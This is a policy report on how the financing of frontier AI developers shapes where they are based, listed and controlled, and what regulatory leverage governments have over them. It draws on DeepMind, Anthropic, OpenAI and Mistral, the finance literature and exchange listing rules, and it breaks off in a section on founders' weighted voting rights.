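# How Capital Markets Influence Where Frontier AI Companies Are Based, and Which Governments Can Regulate Them

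## What it means for a country to host a frontier AI developer

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence models that are among the most capable available. Most are American or Chinese, and Europe has one or two, depending on how one counts. Training these models costs more than investors in most countries can supply, so a developer's search for funding affects where it registers, where its shares trade, who controls it and where its staff work.

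A government adviser looking at this industry wants to know whether a leading AI company will set up in the country and, if one does, whether that will let the government regulate it. The second question is about regulatory leverage, meaning a government's practical ability to make a developer do, stop or disclose something. Britain's experience with Google DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, suggests that having a company's offices in the capital does not guarantee this leverage.

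### From founding to the stock market

A company that trains AI models spends heavily for years before its revenue covers its costs. Banks are wary of lending to a company with no steady income, so it sells shares. Each sale gives investors part of the company, so its fundraising history is also a record of who came to own it.

The earliest outside money usually comes from venture capital funds, which buy shares in young private companies. A fund buys into many companies, expects to lose its money on a good number of them, and hopes that one or two will pay for the rest. DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in 2010, started this way. Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* that Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel at a conference in San Francisco, and that Thiel put in $2 million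 for half the company. That was a very low price, but Hassabis had no other offer, because a saleable AI product was clearly more than a decade away.

Venture funds have to repay their own backers, usually within about ten years. They do it by selling their shares, either when a larger company buys the startup or after the startup goes public. DeepMind's investors sold their shares to Google. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, stayed independent long enough to go public.

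After their early funding rounds and before any stock market listing, private companies can raise much larger sums, called growth capital, from investors such as big asset managers and sovereign wealth funds. Anthropic raised $65 billion in one such round in May 2026. Some of these investors are strategic, meaning they buy shares partly because they also do business with the company. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes two of them. The chip company Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers it loans to help pay for that equipment, and bought about $1 billion of its stock in November 2026. Google bought about $10 billion of stock, and the further financing that Anthropic could request from Google fell from $20 billion to $10 billion. Google had therefore already offered most of this money on conditions. Google also competes with Anthropic and, according to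 The State of AI, reportedly owns roughly 14 percent of it.

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public on a stock exchange. In the United States, the process starts with a registration statement filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal securities regulator. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft before it had set a price or a number of shares. It later gave a range of $70 to $78 a share, settled on $83 on November 18, and began trading on the Nasdaq exchange the next day, according to Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic goes public*. Anthropic had sold 1.127 billion shares by the time the sale closed (Anthropic, 2026). The IPO was the largest in history, overtaking SpaceX's, according to Combs (2026), in *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*. Once trading starts, investors buy from one another and the company gets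 nothing from those trades, but it can still sell new shares later. Anthropic may need to do so, as The Irish Times expects it to burn billions of dollars in its first years on the market (*After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?*, 2026).

### Five layers of hosting

A country can "host" an AI company in at least five senses, and any one of them can be true without the others.

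- The legal seat is the jurisdiction whose company law governs the firm, often not where its people work. This law settles what directors owe and to whom. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, an American legal form whose directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects.
- Headquarters and staff are where the leaders make decisions and the researchers work. These usually go together, but a company can move its leaders and leave its laboratories where they are.
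- The listing venue is the exchange on which the company's shares trade, which brings that exchange's rules and its securities regulator. A private company has no listing venue.
- The controlling owners are whoever can appoint and remove the people in charge. They need not be the people who put in the most money. Anthropic has five classes of shares, and Vonk's reading of its prospectus is that the new investors pay without deciding.
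- Computing sites are the data centres where the developer trains and runs its models. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, warn against counting every data centre here. A cloud region, the local group of data centres through which a provider rents out computing, may contain few of the specialised chips that training requires.

Each layer gives a government a different hold on the company, and some of those holds are much stronger than others.

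### DeepMind, where the layers came apart

DeepMind had raised about $50 million when Google bought it, according to a Re/code estimate cited by Business Insider, which also reports that a company-data service showed $23 million of cash on hand. Silicon UK reports that DeepMind had raised more than $50 million and had at least 50 people. Mallaby gives the purchase price as £400 million, or $658 million, while other reports at the time gave figures as low as $400 million.

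American investors already owned a large part of DeepMind before its sale. According to Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*, which draws on Britain's company register, Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, had about 27 percent of the shares and Hassabis about 21 percent. The three cofounders together held about 31 percent, so the headline is true only of each one individually. A DeepMind spokesperson said the founders always had a majority on the board, so they had control even though Founders Fund had the largest stake.

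Mallaby's account at the Council on Foreign Relations gives two reasons why DeepMind's founders sold. Thiel's partners asked where the product was and did not keep investing. The research also needed a great many computers, which is why Hassabis turned down Musk, who wanted to buy the company but had no serious computing power at the time. DeepMind's financial accounts from after the sale support the point about money. In 2015 it lost £54.3 million, with £44.3 million going on payroll and related charges, so one year's loss under Google was larger than the estimated total the company had raised before the sale. Its earlier investors could not have supported DeepMind at the scale Google built. It is harder to say whether a smaller, slower DeepMind could have stayed independent. There is also little evidence about what British funds would have done. Mallaby describes a London financier who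 heard Hassabis's pitch over lunch and offered him a job as a currency trader, but that was in the late 1990s, when Hassabis was raising money for a computer games company.

According to Pulse, Thiel, an investor in DeepMind, wanted it to move to Silicon Valley, and so did Google and Facebook when they were bidding for it. Hassabis changed Thiel's mind, and the company was still in London after Google bought it. DeepMind grew from fewer than 100 people to more than 500 within about three years. Mallaby says Google came to spend nearly a billion dollars a year on research there.

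People in London's technology industry still argue about the sale. Many think Britain sold a potential national champion too early. Mallaby calls that "rubbish" and counts it a victory that Californians paid for a British research centre. The critics care mostly about who owns the company, while Mallaby cares mostly about where the scientists work and who pays them. Both can be right, so an adviser has to decide which of these the government wants before calling the sale a success or a failure.

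Google's ownership of DeepMind mattered when the founders wanted to leave. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) reports, from Mallaby's biography, that Hassabis and Suleyman got the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards making DeepMind independent again. Lawyers and bankers pressed Google for three years, but Google did not let DeepMind go. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its AI lab in California.

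Google changed DeepMind's leadership in August 2026. Hassabis became chair, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and the Gemini models, reporting directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). Kavukcuoglu had moved to Mountain View, California, within the past year, and *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026) reports that oversight of Gemini moved with him. Several engineers told Nolan (2026), in *Google’s DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, that London had been losing power for some time. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that London remains central and that DeepMind keeps its research autonomy. The spokesperson may be right about the research, but the person in charge of Gemini now works in California and reports to someone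 else there, and Google could arrange that without asking anyone in Britain.

### Where the main developers sit

The table places nine developers by layer as of late 2026. It includes Chinese companies because their leading systems are only about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones, according to mid-2026 assessments that Prabhakar and colleagues cite.

| Developer | Legal seat | Headquarters | Listing venue | Controlling owners | Main computing sites |
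|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US (Delaware) | San Francisco | Nasdaq | No single owner; a trust has a role in governance | US |
| OpenAI | US (Delaware) | San Francisco | None as of June 2026; reportedly planning one | A US nonprofit foundation; Microsoft has a large stake | US |
| Google DeepMind | UK, with a US parent | London; Gemini's leadership in California | Nasdaq, through Alphabet | Alphabet, Google's parent | Google's data centres, mostly US |
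| xAI (part of SpaceX) | US | US | US, through SpaceX | Elon Musk | US |
| Mistral | France | Paris | None | Founders; the Dutch firm ASML has a large stake | Europe |
| DeepSeek | China | Hangzhou | None | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng | China |
| Moonshot | Offshore parent, by press reports | Beijing | None known | Its founder; Alibaba has a large stake | China |
| Zhipu | China | Beijing | Hong Kong | Founders, with state-backed investors | China |
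| MiniMax | Cayman Islands | Shanghai | Hong Kong | Its founder; Alibaba has a stake | Mostly China |

The table's entries for Moonshot and DeepSeek are the least certain because private companies, unlike listed ones, can choose what to disclose about their ownership. OpenAI's entry could soon be out of date, since WNYC's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* described an OpenAI listing as widely expected. The computing column is the least clear because developers rent much of their capacity. Anthropic, for example, has reportedly agreed to pay SpaceX, which owns its competitor xAI, about $1.25 billion a month for computing through 2029.

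Three of the four developers with American owners have every layer in the United States. DeepMind is the only company in the table whose controlling owner is based in a different country from its headquarters, so conclusions about foreign control depend heavily on that one case. MiniMax is split differently, with its staff in Shanghai, its legal seat in the Caribbean and its shares listed in Hong Kong. The table leaves out companies that never raised enough money to reach the frontier, though these would be the most useful cases for judging the effect of finance.

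### Why the developers are where they are

One popular explanation for the American rows is that developers are drawn to deep capital markets, where many investors hold large sums and will buy big blocks of risky shares. This claim has two versions. The first is that only a few places can supply tens of billions of dollars, so developers end up owned, listed or based there. The second emphasises people. Mallaby argues that Silicon Valley stands out for its network, in which ideas, people and money keep combining in new companies, and that venture capitalists create this network by moving around it like bees between flowers. A government could address a shortage of cash with a large public fund, but the fund would not by itself produce the network.

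Each version is also ambiguous unless we specify which layer it refers to. For example, "capital draws developers" could mean that founders move their offices, or only that they sell control to foreign investors and stay where they are.

The first of four rival explanations is talent. Developers settle where researchers already live, and investors follow them. Talent and capital are hard to separate as explanations because researchers are paid partly in shares. Google engineers told Nolan that some colleagues had left to get shares in rival companies before those companies went public.

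A company may also base itself where it can sell most easily, and in Europe it faces different rules from one country to the next. interface's *European AI Competitiveness Beyond Frontier Models*, a study by a European policy think tank, attributes many startups' moves abroad to both these barriers and the shortage of growth capital. The study presents this claim as background to a count of 24,468 AI startups, most of them far from the frontier, so it still needs to be checked.

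Computing power could also decide where a developer is based, since developers need chips and electricity on a scale that few places offer. DeepMind's founders chose their buyer partly for its computers. Finally, governments can pay for what their countries lack, as the European Union is trying to do with a planned €5 billion fund for growing companies and more than €30 billion of investment in computing centres. They can also restrict where a company may raise money or whom it may sell itself to.

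## Working out how much money a developer needs and who can supply it

How much a €5 billion fund can help a frontier developer depends on how quickly the developer spends money. It has to pay salaries and train a model before it has anything to sell, and running the model for customers costs more as sales grow. The developer must raise roughly its spending minus its revenue, added up over the years until revenue covers spending.

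OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, shows how large that sum can get. It spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion, according to Financial Times figures in Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. The 2026 figure is about 80 percent above the company's earlier forecast, which implies an increase of about $20 billion, more than three times the size of the EU's fund.

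Longer projections are even less certain. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that OpenAI, in a July presentation for a computing deal, expected negative free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. The same presentation put computing and infrastructure at about $856 billion over the period. The cash figure is much smaller partly because OpenAI expects revenue to cover a lot of the bill, and partly because its partners pay for much of the building. The forecast also depends on OpenAI's expectation that revenue will triple next year, from $35 billion to about $105 billion. If revenue only doubled, OpenAI would be $35 billion short, less whatever it saved by serving fewer customers.

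Anthropic's accounts look very different, although its headline losses are larger. It lost $42 billion in 2025, but $34 billion of that was an accounting charge (Dina, 2026, *'We must pay Google the difference'*). The charge comes from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can turn into shares. When the shares rise in value, so does the amount the company owes on paper, but it pays out no cash. Its operating loss, which excludes the charge, was a little over $8 billion (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had $16.3 billion of revenue and an operating loss of $693 million, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

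Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. By that count, it reached the frontier on about $10 billion of investors' money, an amount that a medium-sized country might seem able to supply.

I doubt that the inference holds. Anthropic had also committed to buy $518 billion of computing, most of which it cannot cancel, and Mowshowitz puts its commitments by late October at roughly $800 billion. A company that builds data centres for one customer wants to know that the customer can pay, so the money in Anthropic's bank account probably reassures suppliers even while it is unspent. A country estimating how much a developer needs should therefore count the money suppliers will want to see as well as the money the developer will spend.

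The cost of the leading edge also rises by a factor of two to three and a half each year, according to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) in *Sovereign by necessity?*. At that rate, it would be 8 to 43 times as high after three years. A government fund sized to today's costs would probably be too small before it had made its last investment. A developer content to stay some way behind the leaders needs much less money.

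### Why lenders will not cover it alone

Governments and large companies borrow hundreds of billions of dollars, so why should an AI developer sell shares at all?

Suppose a developer has a one in five chance of becoming worth twenty times what its investors paid, and otherwise fails completely. A shareholder who puts in $100 gets back $400 on average. A lender who puts in $100 loses it in four cases out of five, and in the fifth gets back only the loan plus interest. To break even on average, the lender would have to charge 400 percent interest, and owing that much would make the company even more likely to fail.

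Lenders normally protect themselves by requiring collateral, which is property they can seize and sell if the borrower doesn't repay. But a developer's most valuable assets are its models and researchers, which make poor collateral because a rival may match the models within months and the researchers can resign. Chips are better collateral, though they lose value as newer ones arrive, and developers often rent them.

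According to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026), OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes its borrowing expensive. It has a credit line of about $4.7 billion from a group of banks, equal to about 4 percent of the $122 billion share sale it announced in March. It had not used the credit line when it announced the sale.

Lenders are more willing to finance a developer when another company guarantees the debt. capefearadvisors' series *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which pieces together Anthropic's finances from other companies' filings, describes a financing vehicle that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of the vehicle's roughly $35 billion of debt, so the lenders are relying mostly on Broadcom. Woodward and Rogoyski say that most frontier laboratories have a ratio of debt to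 income that few other industries would tolerate. That may be true if one counts the debts of the companies around them, but it fits poorly with a developer that has not drawn on its credit line.

Debt will probably matter more as revenue grows, and both Anthropic and OpenAI plan to borrow to fund their growth. But a young developer first needs investors to buy its shares.

### Dependence on external finance

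Economists have a measure for this need. In Rajan and Zingales (1996), in *Financial Dependence and Growth*, which the *American Economic Review* published in 1998, a firm's dependence on external finance is the part of its investment that it cannot pay for out of its own operations:

dependence = (investment − cash flow from operations) ÷ investment

A firm that invests $100 million and brings in $40 million from its business has a dependence of 0.6. OpenAI's dependence in 2025 was about 0.62 if all of its spending counts as investment, which is a looser definition than economists use. About 62 cents of each dollar it spent had to come from new or earlier investment.

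Rajan and Zingales tested whether well-developed financial markets cause growth or merely accompany it. They compared industries within countries, because differences between rich and poor countries could also come from courts, schools and roads. If finance causes growth, easy access to outside money should help industries that need a lot of it more than industries that can fund themselves.

They needed a ranking of industries by how much outside money each one needs, and they took it from American listed companies. Their reasoning was that American markets work well enough for firms to raise about as much as they want, so what those firms raise shows what their industry requires. The test then looks like this:

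growth of an industry in a country = country effect + industry effect + b × (industry's dependence × country's financial development) + other controls

The country effect removes anything that helps every industry in one country, such as good government, and the industry effect removes anything that helps one industry everywhere, such as a worldwide boom in computers. The coefficient b is then positive if dependent industries grow disproportionately faster in financially developed countries. Rajan and Zingales found that they did, across a large sample of countries in the 1980s, and argued that reverse causation, outliers and omitted factors were unlikely to explain the result.

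The ranking is the easiest part of the method to criticize. An industry might raise a lot of money in America because it has unusually good prospects there, in which case the test partly measures prospects. For this kind of reason, Fisman and Love (2003) re-examined the assumptions and tried rival interpretations in *Financial Dependence and Growth Revisited*.

Rajan and Zingales studied growth in general. *Financial development and innovation* (Hsu, Tian and Xu, 2014) studied innovation in 32 developed and emerging countries and separated stock markets from credit markets, which is closer to the choice an AI developer faces. Industries that were high-tech and dependent on outside money innovated disproportionately more where stock markets were better developed. Better-developed credit markets did not help in the same way. A later paper, *Stock market, credit market, and heterogeneous innovations*,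 summarises this credit result and similar ones as showing little or even a negative effect.

The lending example suggests this, and there is some further support. *Stock markets, credit markets, and technology-led growth*, which covers 38 countries, finds that countries with more developed stock markets have larger high-tech sectors, but finds no such link for credit markets. Economists have not settled the matter, however. *Industry Growth and Capital Allocation* (Beck and Levine, 2002) finds no evidence that market-based financial systems have an advantage over bank-based ones, or the reverse.

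Those disputes matter less for this question than the fact that the studies measure averages across many ordinary firms within a country. Such averages can't be used to predict where one very large company will put its headquarters, and a company can raise money abroad without moving. The studies do support the narrower claim that a country with large banks and a thin stock market is badly placed to fund this kind of business.

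### The 2026 rounds and the size of fund they require

One or more investors lead each funding round, and they usually negotiate the price and put in a large part of the money. The three rounds below show how much American and European sums differ.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month in 2026 | March | May | September |
| Amount | $122 billion | $65 billion | €3 billion |
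| Company's value after the round | $852 billion | $965 billion | Just over €21 billion |
| Share of the company sold | About 14% | About 7% | About 14% |
| Leading investors | Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Sequoia | Samsung Electronics |

Mistral sold about twice as large a share of itself as Anthropic did but raised roughly a twentieth as much money. A developer with a high valuation can raise large sums while its existing owners give up only a small share, so the amount raised is a limited guide to how much control they lose.

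Now suppose that 20 investors split Anthropic's $65 billion equally. Each would pay $3.25 billion. Investment funds usually limit how much they put into one company, so that a single failure cannot sink them. With a limit of 10 percent, a fund would need $32.5 billion to take one of the 20 places. More generally:

fund size needed = round ÷ (number of investors × maximum share of the fund in one company)

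The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Anthropic (2026) said that cloud companies had already promised $15 billion of the round, which leaves $50 billion. It also named about 30 other investors, which reduces the average investment to about $1.7 billion and the required fund size to about $17 billion. Raising the limit to 20 percent would halve the required fund size again. Fund managers can also invite their own backers to invest directly alongside the fund, so a smaller fund could arrange an investment of the same size.

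European growth funds fall short even after these adjustments. The Swedish investment firm EQT finished raising a €2.4 billion growth fund in 2022, one of the larger ones in Europe. If it put 10 percent of the fund into one company, it could invest €240 million. The €5 billion Scaleup Europe Fund could invest €500 million on the same basis, and filling a $65 billion round would take more than a hundred funds of that size.

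Mistral named 23 investors in its €3 billion raise, an average of about €130 million each. A fund investing 10% of its money in the company would need about €1.3 billion to contribute that much. Europe has funds of that size, so they could support a developer as large as Mistral, but they probably couldn't support one that spends as much as Anthropic.

### Who fills the gap in the United States

Few American venture capital funds have $32.5 billion either. The American rounds closed because several other kinds of investor joined in.

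Many venture capital funds get money from pension funds. A 1974 law required American pension managers to invest with the care of a prudent person, and many took this to rule out risky young companies. In 1979 the Department of Labor clarified that managers should judge an investment as part of the whole portfolio, so a small holding in venture capital could be prudent. *The Venture Capital Revolution* (Gompers and Lerner, 2001) found that pension funds supplied 15 percent of the money going into new venture funds in 1978 and more than half in 1986. There were other changes in those years, including a cut in capital gains tax, so the clarification cannot explain the whole increase.

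Retirement savings now also reach developers through large asset managers. Capital Group co-led Anthropic's round, and Fidelity and T. Rowe Price took part. Each manages more than a trillion dollars, so an investment of one or two billion is a tiny share of that. The University of California's investment office, which manages the university's pension fund, invested in OpenAI's round.

The biggest sums in OpenAI's $122 billion round came from companies that sell things to developers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that Amazon agreed to put in $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, which together make up 90 percent of the round. OpenAI raised over $3 billion more from individuals through banks (OpenAI, 2026). Venture funds, asset managers, sovereign funds and other investors therefore supplied about $9 billion, which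 is much closer to a European scale than the full $122 billion.

Amazon will pay $35 billion of its $50 billion investment in OpenAI only if OpenAI goes public or reaches a technological milestone. Amazon and Nvidia also expect to get some of their money back as sales, because they rent or sell computing to OpenAI. Amazon has a similar relationship with Anthropic. It bought $8 billion of Anthropic's convertible notes between 2023 and 2025 and offered it a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity. A country without a big cloud company or chip maker has no domestic investor with the same reason to invest.

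Funding a developer does not necessarily give an investor a say in how it is run. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares, held mainly by strategic business partners. Anthropic could insist on this partly because several investors were competing to fund it.

Sovereign wealth funds, which invest states' savings, supply another part of the money. Singapore's Temasek and Abu Dhabi's MGX invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and GIC, also from Singapore, co-led Anthropic's round. ActuIA's *Anthropic at $965B* reports that no European public fund took part in that round. The Scottish firm Baillie Gifford, a private European investor, did take part.

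Even the deep capital markets of the United States have not guaranteed OpenAI money at the price it wants. By early December it was still trying to close a further round of $20 billion, already scaled back, and had given investors more time. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to go public at a lower price than it was asking unless sentiment about AI improved quickly.

### Why European savings reach growth companies less

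Europeans have ample savings. The European Commission estimated in 2025 that EU households kept about €10 trillion in bank deposits. But banks have to be able to return deposits, so they lend to borrowers who can offer collateral or steady income, which makes them the part of the financial system least suited to funding an AI developer.

Pension funds are the other large pool of capital, and their size depends partly on the design of the welfare state. Germany, France and Italy pay most pensions directly out of current workers' contributions, so they have built up much less pension capital than the United States. The Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Britain do have large pension funds.

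In Britain, the older schemes that promise workers a fixed pension have moved heavily into government bonds, whose payments match the pensions they owe. The newer schemes, in which each worker has a personal pot, compete on low fees, and the government caps charges on their default funds at 0.75 percent a year. Venture funds commonly charge 2 percent a year plus a fifth of the profits. The government exempted some performance fees from the cap in 2023, but schemes still have reason to avoid those fees because they compete on price.

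Small funds also tend to stay small. Suppose a big Dutch pension fund wants to put €500 million into a fund for European growth companies, but does not want to supply more than a fifth of the fund's money. It needs a fund of at least €2.5 billion, and Europe has few. An American fund can take the whole sum, so the money goes to America and the European funds remain too small to attract the next pension fund. This is a good argument for a public fund that is large from the start, because, unlike another small fund, it could break this cycle.

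Norway's sovereign wealth fund is the largest in the world, but its mandate limits it almost entirely to listed shares, bonds, property and renewable energy infrastructure. It can buy a developer's shares after the company goes public, but by then the company has usually settled where it is based and who controls it.

### Mistral's €3 billion round

Mistral is the best test of whether Europe can fund a frontier AI developer. In September 2026, three years after its launch, it announced what it called the largest share sale ever by a European technology company. A year earlier it had raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion, in a round led by ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines.

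Samsung Electronics led Mistral's new round. According to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, the co-leads were PSG Equity, an American growth investor that already owned shares, and the Scaleup Europe Fund, a new investor. As Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, the European Commission set up the fund so that Europe's largest technology companies would not have to raise money abroad. In May, the Commission chose EQT to manage it.

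The other new investors were the private equity firm Advent, funds that BlackRock manages, and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg. Seventeen other existing shareholders bought more shares. They were the technology companies ASML, Nvidia and Salesforce (through its venture arm), the banks BNP Paribas, Bpifrance and Belfius, and eleven investment firms: Lightspeed, a16z, General Catalyst, Index Ventures, Headline, Phoenix Court, Korelya Capital, Eurazeo, Carmignac, DST Global and Hillspire.

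Stanciuc emphasizes that manufacturers led both of the last two rounds, and contrasts this industrial backing with American venture capital. This is a fair description of the lead investors, but at least nine of the 23 named investors are American. They include three of Silicon Valley's best-known venture firms, and Lightspeed and General Catalyst also invested in Anthropic.

At least four investors had a government behind them: the Scaleup Europe Fund, Luxembourg, Bpifrance (the French state's investment bank) and Belfius (a Belgian state-owned bank). There is little evidence that public money made up for a lack of private money. Mistral did not publish how much each investor paid. If the Scaleup Europe Fund kept to a 10 percent limit, it paid at most €500 million, a sixth of the total. Samsung had been in talks in the summer at a valuation of around €20 billion, so a large private investor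 was interested.

I think the public investors made the round larger and more European, and that Mistral would probably have raised a good deal of money without them. They did not remove the need for foreign capital, since Samsung, a Korean company, still led the round. That is awkward for a fund meant to keep companies from raising money abroad. Whether it matters depends on what Samsung got in return, and the announcement gives no details of board seats or voting rights.

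It is also unclear what €3 billion buys. Mistral said that it would spend the money on frontier research, computing capacity and expansion abroad, and it says that customers now want control over data and infrastructure. This strategy fits Woodward and Rogoyski's argument that most states can get control over how and where AI systems run, but cannot afford to train models at the leaders' pace. On their view, public money in a company like Mistral is worth spending to gain that control, but is unlikely to let a state keep up with the leaders in training models.

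### What Britain and the EU have put on the table

Britain has turned to its pension funds for investment. In the Mansion House Accord of May 2025, 17 workplace pension providers said they would aim to put 10 percent of their default funds into private markets by 2030, with half of that in Britain. The government expected this to release £50 billion, including £25 billion for Britain. Spread over five years, the British share is about £5 billion a year, roughly a seventh of the cash OpenAI expects to burn in 2026. Growth companies will get only part of it, because private markets also include property, infrastructure and private loans.

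The accord is voluntary, but the pensions bill that the government introduced a month later included a reserve power to make schemes invest in this way. Critics can object that pension managers owe their duty to savers, who may not want their retirement to depend on a national champion. Supporters can reply that American pension funds have invested in venture capital for decades without ruining people's retirements, but those funds chose to do so and had many more companies to choose from.

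The British state also invests directly. The National Wealth Fund has £27.8 billion but, despite its name, resembles a public investment bank more than Singapore's funds, and it concentrates on clean energy and industry. The British Business Bank backs smaller companies and venture funds, and its capacity rose to £25.6 billion in 2025. Either could buy a meaningful stake in a young AI company, but would have to give up most of its other work to lead a funding round on the scale of Anthropic's.

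The European Tech Champions Initiative began in 2023 with €3.75 billion from the European Investment Bank and several EU member states. It addresses the problem of small funds by investing in large growth funds, which then pick the companies. The Scaleup Europe Fund buys shares in companies directly.

The EU's largest commitment is to computing. The more than €30 billion of investment that interface describes covers 19 "AI factories" and five much larger "gigafactories". Computing is the biggest item in a developer's budget, so cheap access to it could reduce the equity a company must raise, and might help more than a share purchase would. But the 24 sites serve researchers and startups in many countries, so one company is unlikely to get most of their capacity, which is roughly what a frontier developer would want.

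### Developers that live on a parent's profits

Some developers barely need the capital market. Google DeepMind pays for its research out of the profits of Google's other businesses, chiefly advertising. Alphabet made about $100 billion of profit in 2024, more than enough to pay for all of Anthropic's May round. DeepSeek also started this way, with money from its founder's hedge fund.

In Rajan and Zingales's terms, a laboratory like DeepMind depends almost wholly on outside money, while its parent group does not depend on it at all. Because the parent funds it, the laboratory does not have to persuade new investors every year or so. The parent can also wait longer for a product than DeepMind's early investors were willing to.

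The disadvantage of being owned by a larger company is that the laboratory has only one source of money. Anthropic could use the competition between Amazon and Google to negotiate, and could give both of them non-voting shares. DeepMind had no such bargaining position once Google owned it.

The two funding models differ less than they used to. When Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank supply 90 percent of a round, OpenAI also depends largely on other companies' money, though it has three backers and remains a separate company.

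In a country without a deep capital market, a rich domestic parent company could fund an AI developer, and ASML's investment in Mistral is a step in that direction, but few European technology companies make enough profit to do this. ASML is among the most valuable technology companies in Europe, and its entire 2024 profit of about €7.6 billion would cover about ten weeks of OpenAI's expected cash burn for 2026.

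## Checking whether stock exchange rules let a developer go public

A developer without a rich parent company depends on investors who expect to sell their shares one day. These investors want to know in advance who could buy the shares, so they may refuse to invest if no suitable stock exchange would accept the company, even when a listing is years away.

*Venture Capital and the Structure of Capital Markets* (Black and Gilson, 1998) argues that venture investors can offer founders a certain unwritten deal only in a country with an active stock market. Founders give the investors control now, and if the company succeeds, the investors sell their shares through an IPO and the founders get control back. An IPO makes this possible because it spreads the shares among many small holders and usually leaves the founder in charge, whereas a larger company that bought the shares would take control.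 Investors who break the deal will find it harder to attract the next good founder.

Their evidence comes from comparing countries and from American data over time. The United States had both a large venture capital industry and an active stock market, while Germany and Japan, where companies relied mostly on banks, had neither. Within the United States, venture funds tended to raise more money after years with many IPOs of venture-backed companies. Three countries are too few to rule out other explanations, and a technology boom could produce both the IPOs and the fundraising. *The Determinants of Venture Capital Funding* (Jeng and Wells, 2000) covered 21 countries and also found that IPOs were the strongest driver of venture investment. Across countries, though, IPOs affected later-stage but not early-stage investment. This fits the situation of AI developers well, since European investors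 can fund their early rounds but struggle to fund later ones.

However, a company does not have to list at home. Israeli startups have listed on Nasdaq for decades, and Israel built a large venture capital industry without a deep local market for technology shares. If Israel is typical, a country needs access to a good exchange but not one of its own. But a foreign listing also puts the company under a foreign securities regulator.

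### Profit, revenue and size

Exchanges set entry tests to keep out companies that are too small or too weak for ordinary investors. The traditional test is a record of profits, which most AI developers would fail. Every exchange in the table below now offers some way to list without passing it.

| Exchange | Route for a loss-making developer | Extra votes for founders | Shares the public must hold |
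|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq (Global Select Market) | $850 million value and $90 million revenue | Allowed, with no cap | $45 million worth; no minimum percentage |
| Hong Kong (Chapter 18C) | HK$4 billion value with HK$250 million revenue, or HK$8 billion with less revenue | Up to 10 votes a share, for large companies | 10 to 25 percent, depending on size |
| Shanghai (STAR Market) | 3 billion yuan value and 300 million yuan revenue, or 4 billion yuan value for some technologies | Up to 10 votes a share, for large companies | 10 or 25 percent, depending on size |
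| London | £30 million value | Allowed; no time limit for founders | 10 percent |
| Euronext | Three years of accounts; no profit test | Depends on national company law | Generally 10 percent |

Hong Kong's exchange added Chapter 18C to its rules in 2023 for what it calls specialist technology companies, which include AI developers. It was modeled on the exchange's 2018 chapter for biotechnology companies with no revenue. The thresholds in the table are temporary reductions from HK$6 billion and HK$10 billion that last until the end of August 2027. An applicant must also spend heavily on research and have already raised money from experienced independent investors.

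The STAR Market, which the Shanghai exchange opened in 2019, has five alternative listing tests. The fifth does not require revenue, but the company must have a technology with a large potential market and some results so far. China's securities regulator extended this test to AI companies in June 2025.

In July 2024, the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's securities regulator, merged the London Stock Exchange's two main categories for company shares into one, dropped the requirement for a three-year revenue record, and stopped requiring shareholder votes on most large transactions. Euronext, which runs the exchanges in Paris, Amsterdam and several other European cities, does not require profits on its main markets.

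Mistral's value of just over €21 billion far exceeds every minimum in the table. The numerical tests would probably not keep any frontier developer out of any of these markets, so the rules on voting and on how many shares the company must sell matter more.

### Founders' votes

Weighted voting rights give some shareholders, usually the founders, more votes per share than others. They matter a great deal to a company that sells shares repeatedly. A founder who holds 15 percent of the shares, with ten votes each, has about 64 percent of the votes if all other shares carry one vote. If every share carried one vote, the founder would have 15 percent.

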